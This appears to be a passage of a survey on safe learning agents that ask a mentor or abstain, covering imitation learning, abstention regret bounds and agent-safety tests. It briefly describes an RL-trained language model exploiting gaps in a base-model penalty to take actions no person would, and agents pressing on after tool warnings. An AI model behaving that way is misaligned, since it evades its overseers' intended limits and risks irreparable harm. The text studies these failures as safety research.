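
### Asking when models of the mentor disagree

An agent can also imitate the mentor without using rewards. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, who serves as the mentor. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model has the demonstrator turning left 70% of the time and right 30%, and another gives 60% and 40%, the imitator turns left with probability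 60%, turns right with probability 30% and asks with probability 10%. It asks more when the models disagree more, and it never chooses an action itself if any plausible model gives that action zero probability.

In a small simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps it asked about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The theorem guarantees far less. For the simulation's settings, with equal prior weights, it limits the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and even an imitator that asked at every step would stay below that. Another theorem shows that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, but its bound also shrinks extremely slowly.

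The same idea bears on language model training. Companies often reward a model for good answers and penalise it for straying from a base model that predicts human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this penalty can fail in unfamiliar situations. An ideal Bayesian predictor can't be sure what people would do in those situations, so it gives some probability even to actions that no person would take. A capable agent can then choose those actions with little penalty, and more training data barely helps. In a test with a real language model, the resulting behaviour was bad but not catastrophic. An imitator that asks for help when its models disagree would avoid this problem in theory, because it gives no probability to an action that a plausible model rules out. However, this imitator is intractable, so nobody has been able to test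 it.

### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent without one. In each round, the agent either follows a policy it already has, called committing, or abstains. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining always earns 0.

The agent's policy is known to work for one familiar input, and the agent measures how unfamiliar any other input is by its distance from that one. The reward for committing changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. Regret is the reward the agent would have earned by making the better choice in every round, minus the reward it earned.

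The first of two impossibility theorems shows that the agent needs caution. If very distant inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, then for some reward function, any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms fail this way because they begin by trying every action once.

The second theorem shows that caution can't always succeed. Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds, every input is at distance 1,000, and *L* = 1. Committing might earn 1 every time, or it might lose 999. If the agent never commits, it may give up 1,000 in total, and if it commits once to find out, it may lose 999. Whatever it does, its regret can grow in proportion to the length of the run.

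Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm divides the inputs within a distance of ln *T* into small cells and always abstains beyond that distance. Inside, it commits unless earlier results in the same cell show that committing does harm there. For independent inputs from a fixed distribution, its expected regret per round is at most of the order

$$\frac{(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(\sigma^2 + L)}{T^{1/(n+2)}} + \bar{\nu}(\ln T),$$

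where σ measures the noise in the rewards and ν̄(ln *T*) is the share of inputs beyond the trusted distance. Both terms shrink to zero as runs get longer. The guarantee takes a long time to become useful, though. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most 1 per round. With one dimension and all constants set to 1, even the first term drops below 1 only after about 25 million rounds.

This agent also accepts some harm to learn. In a run of a million rounds, it trusts inputs up to a distance of about 14, so with *L* = 1 it can lose up to 14 from a single commitment. This is small compared with a million possible gains, but those gains don't make up for the loss if a loss of 14 means a death. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because a long enough run can always outweigh it.

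Abstaining, with its reward of 0, is the fallback here, as asking the mentor was in the other models. The theorem assumes that abstaining is harmless for every input. If each abstention instead did a small, known, constant amount of harm, the proof would still hold, because adding that amount to both rewards would restore the original problem. But regret would then leave out most of the harm, since an agent could abstain 900,000 times without any regret as long as committing would have been worse each time.

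The proof fails if the harm from abstaining is unknown and can grow in unfamiliar situations. A driverless car on an icy bridge may be unable to determine whether stopping or continuing is worse. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, with abstaining as one of the two actions.

### What the theorems take as given

| Result | What takes over | What it has to do | What else the proof needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
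| Plaut and colleagues, avoiding catastrophe | A mentor | Answer at once, following a fixed policy that is itself safe enough | A known, learnable class of policies, local generalization and exact distances |
| Plaut and colleagues, irreversible transitions | A mentor | The same, and earn a good reward | The same, with local generalization for transitions |
| Cohen and Hutter | A mentor | Answer at once, and not cause the accident | The true world and the mentor's policy among the agent's hypotheses, and unlimited computing power |
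| Liaw and Plaut | Doing nothing | Earn exactly 0 for every input | Independent inputs, a reward that changes gradually, and one input known to be safe |

In the mentor models, the agent asks a question and the mentor answers it within a single round, and the environment doesn't change in the meantime. None of the proofs covers a mentor with a queue of questions, and the first two don't cover a mentor whose answers change with tiredness.

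A mentor's mistake doesn't count against the agent either, because regret only measures how much worse the agent does than the mentor. When the remote worker in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo car that the school bus had no active signals, the car's regret for that decision would have been zero. If the mentor has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe during the run, an agent with no regret has a 30% chance too. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no available mentor is almost always safe.

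The theorems also describe algorithms that always follow their rule for when to ask. A language model has no such rule built in and has to learn when to stop from its training or instructions. In the AgentAbstain tests, models often continued after a tool returned a warning about a problem.

Telling agents to quit when they lack confidence can make them safer. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave this instruction to agents based on 12 language models. On a scale from 0 to 3, safety rose by an average of 0.40, and by 0.64 for the proprietary models, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. That is a large benefit from a few lines of text, but an average score over test scenarios gives no upper bound on the chance that an agent takes an irreparable action during a long run.
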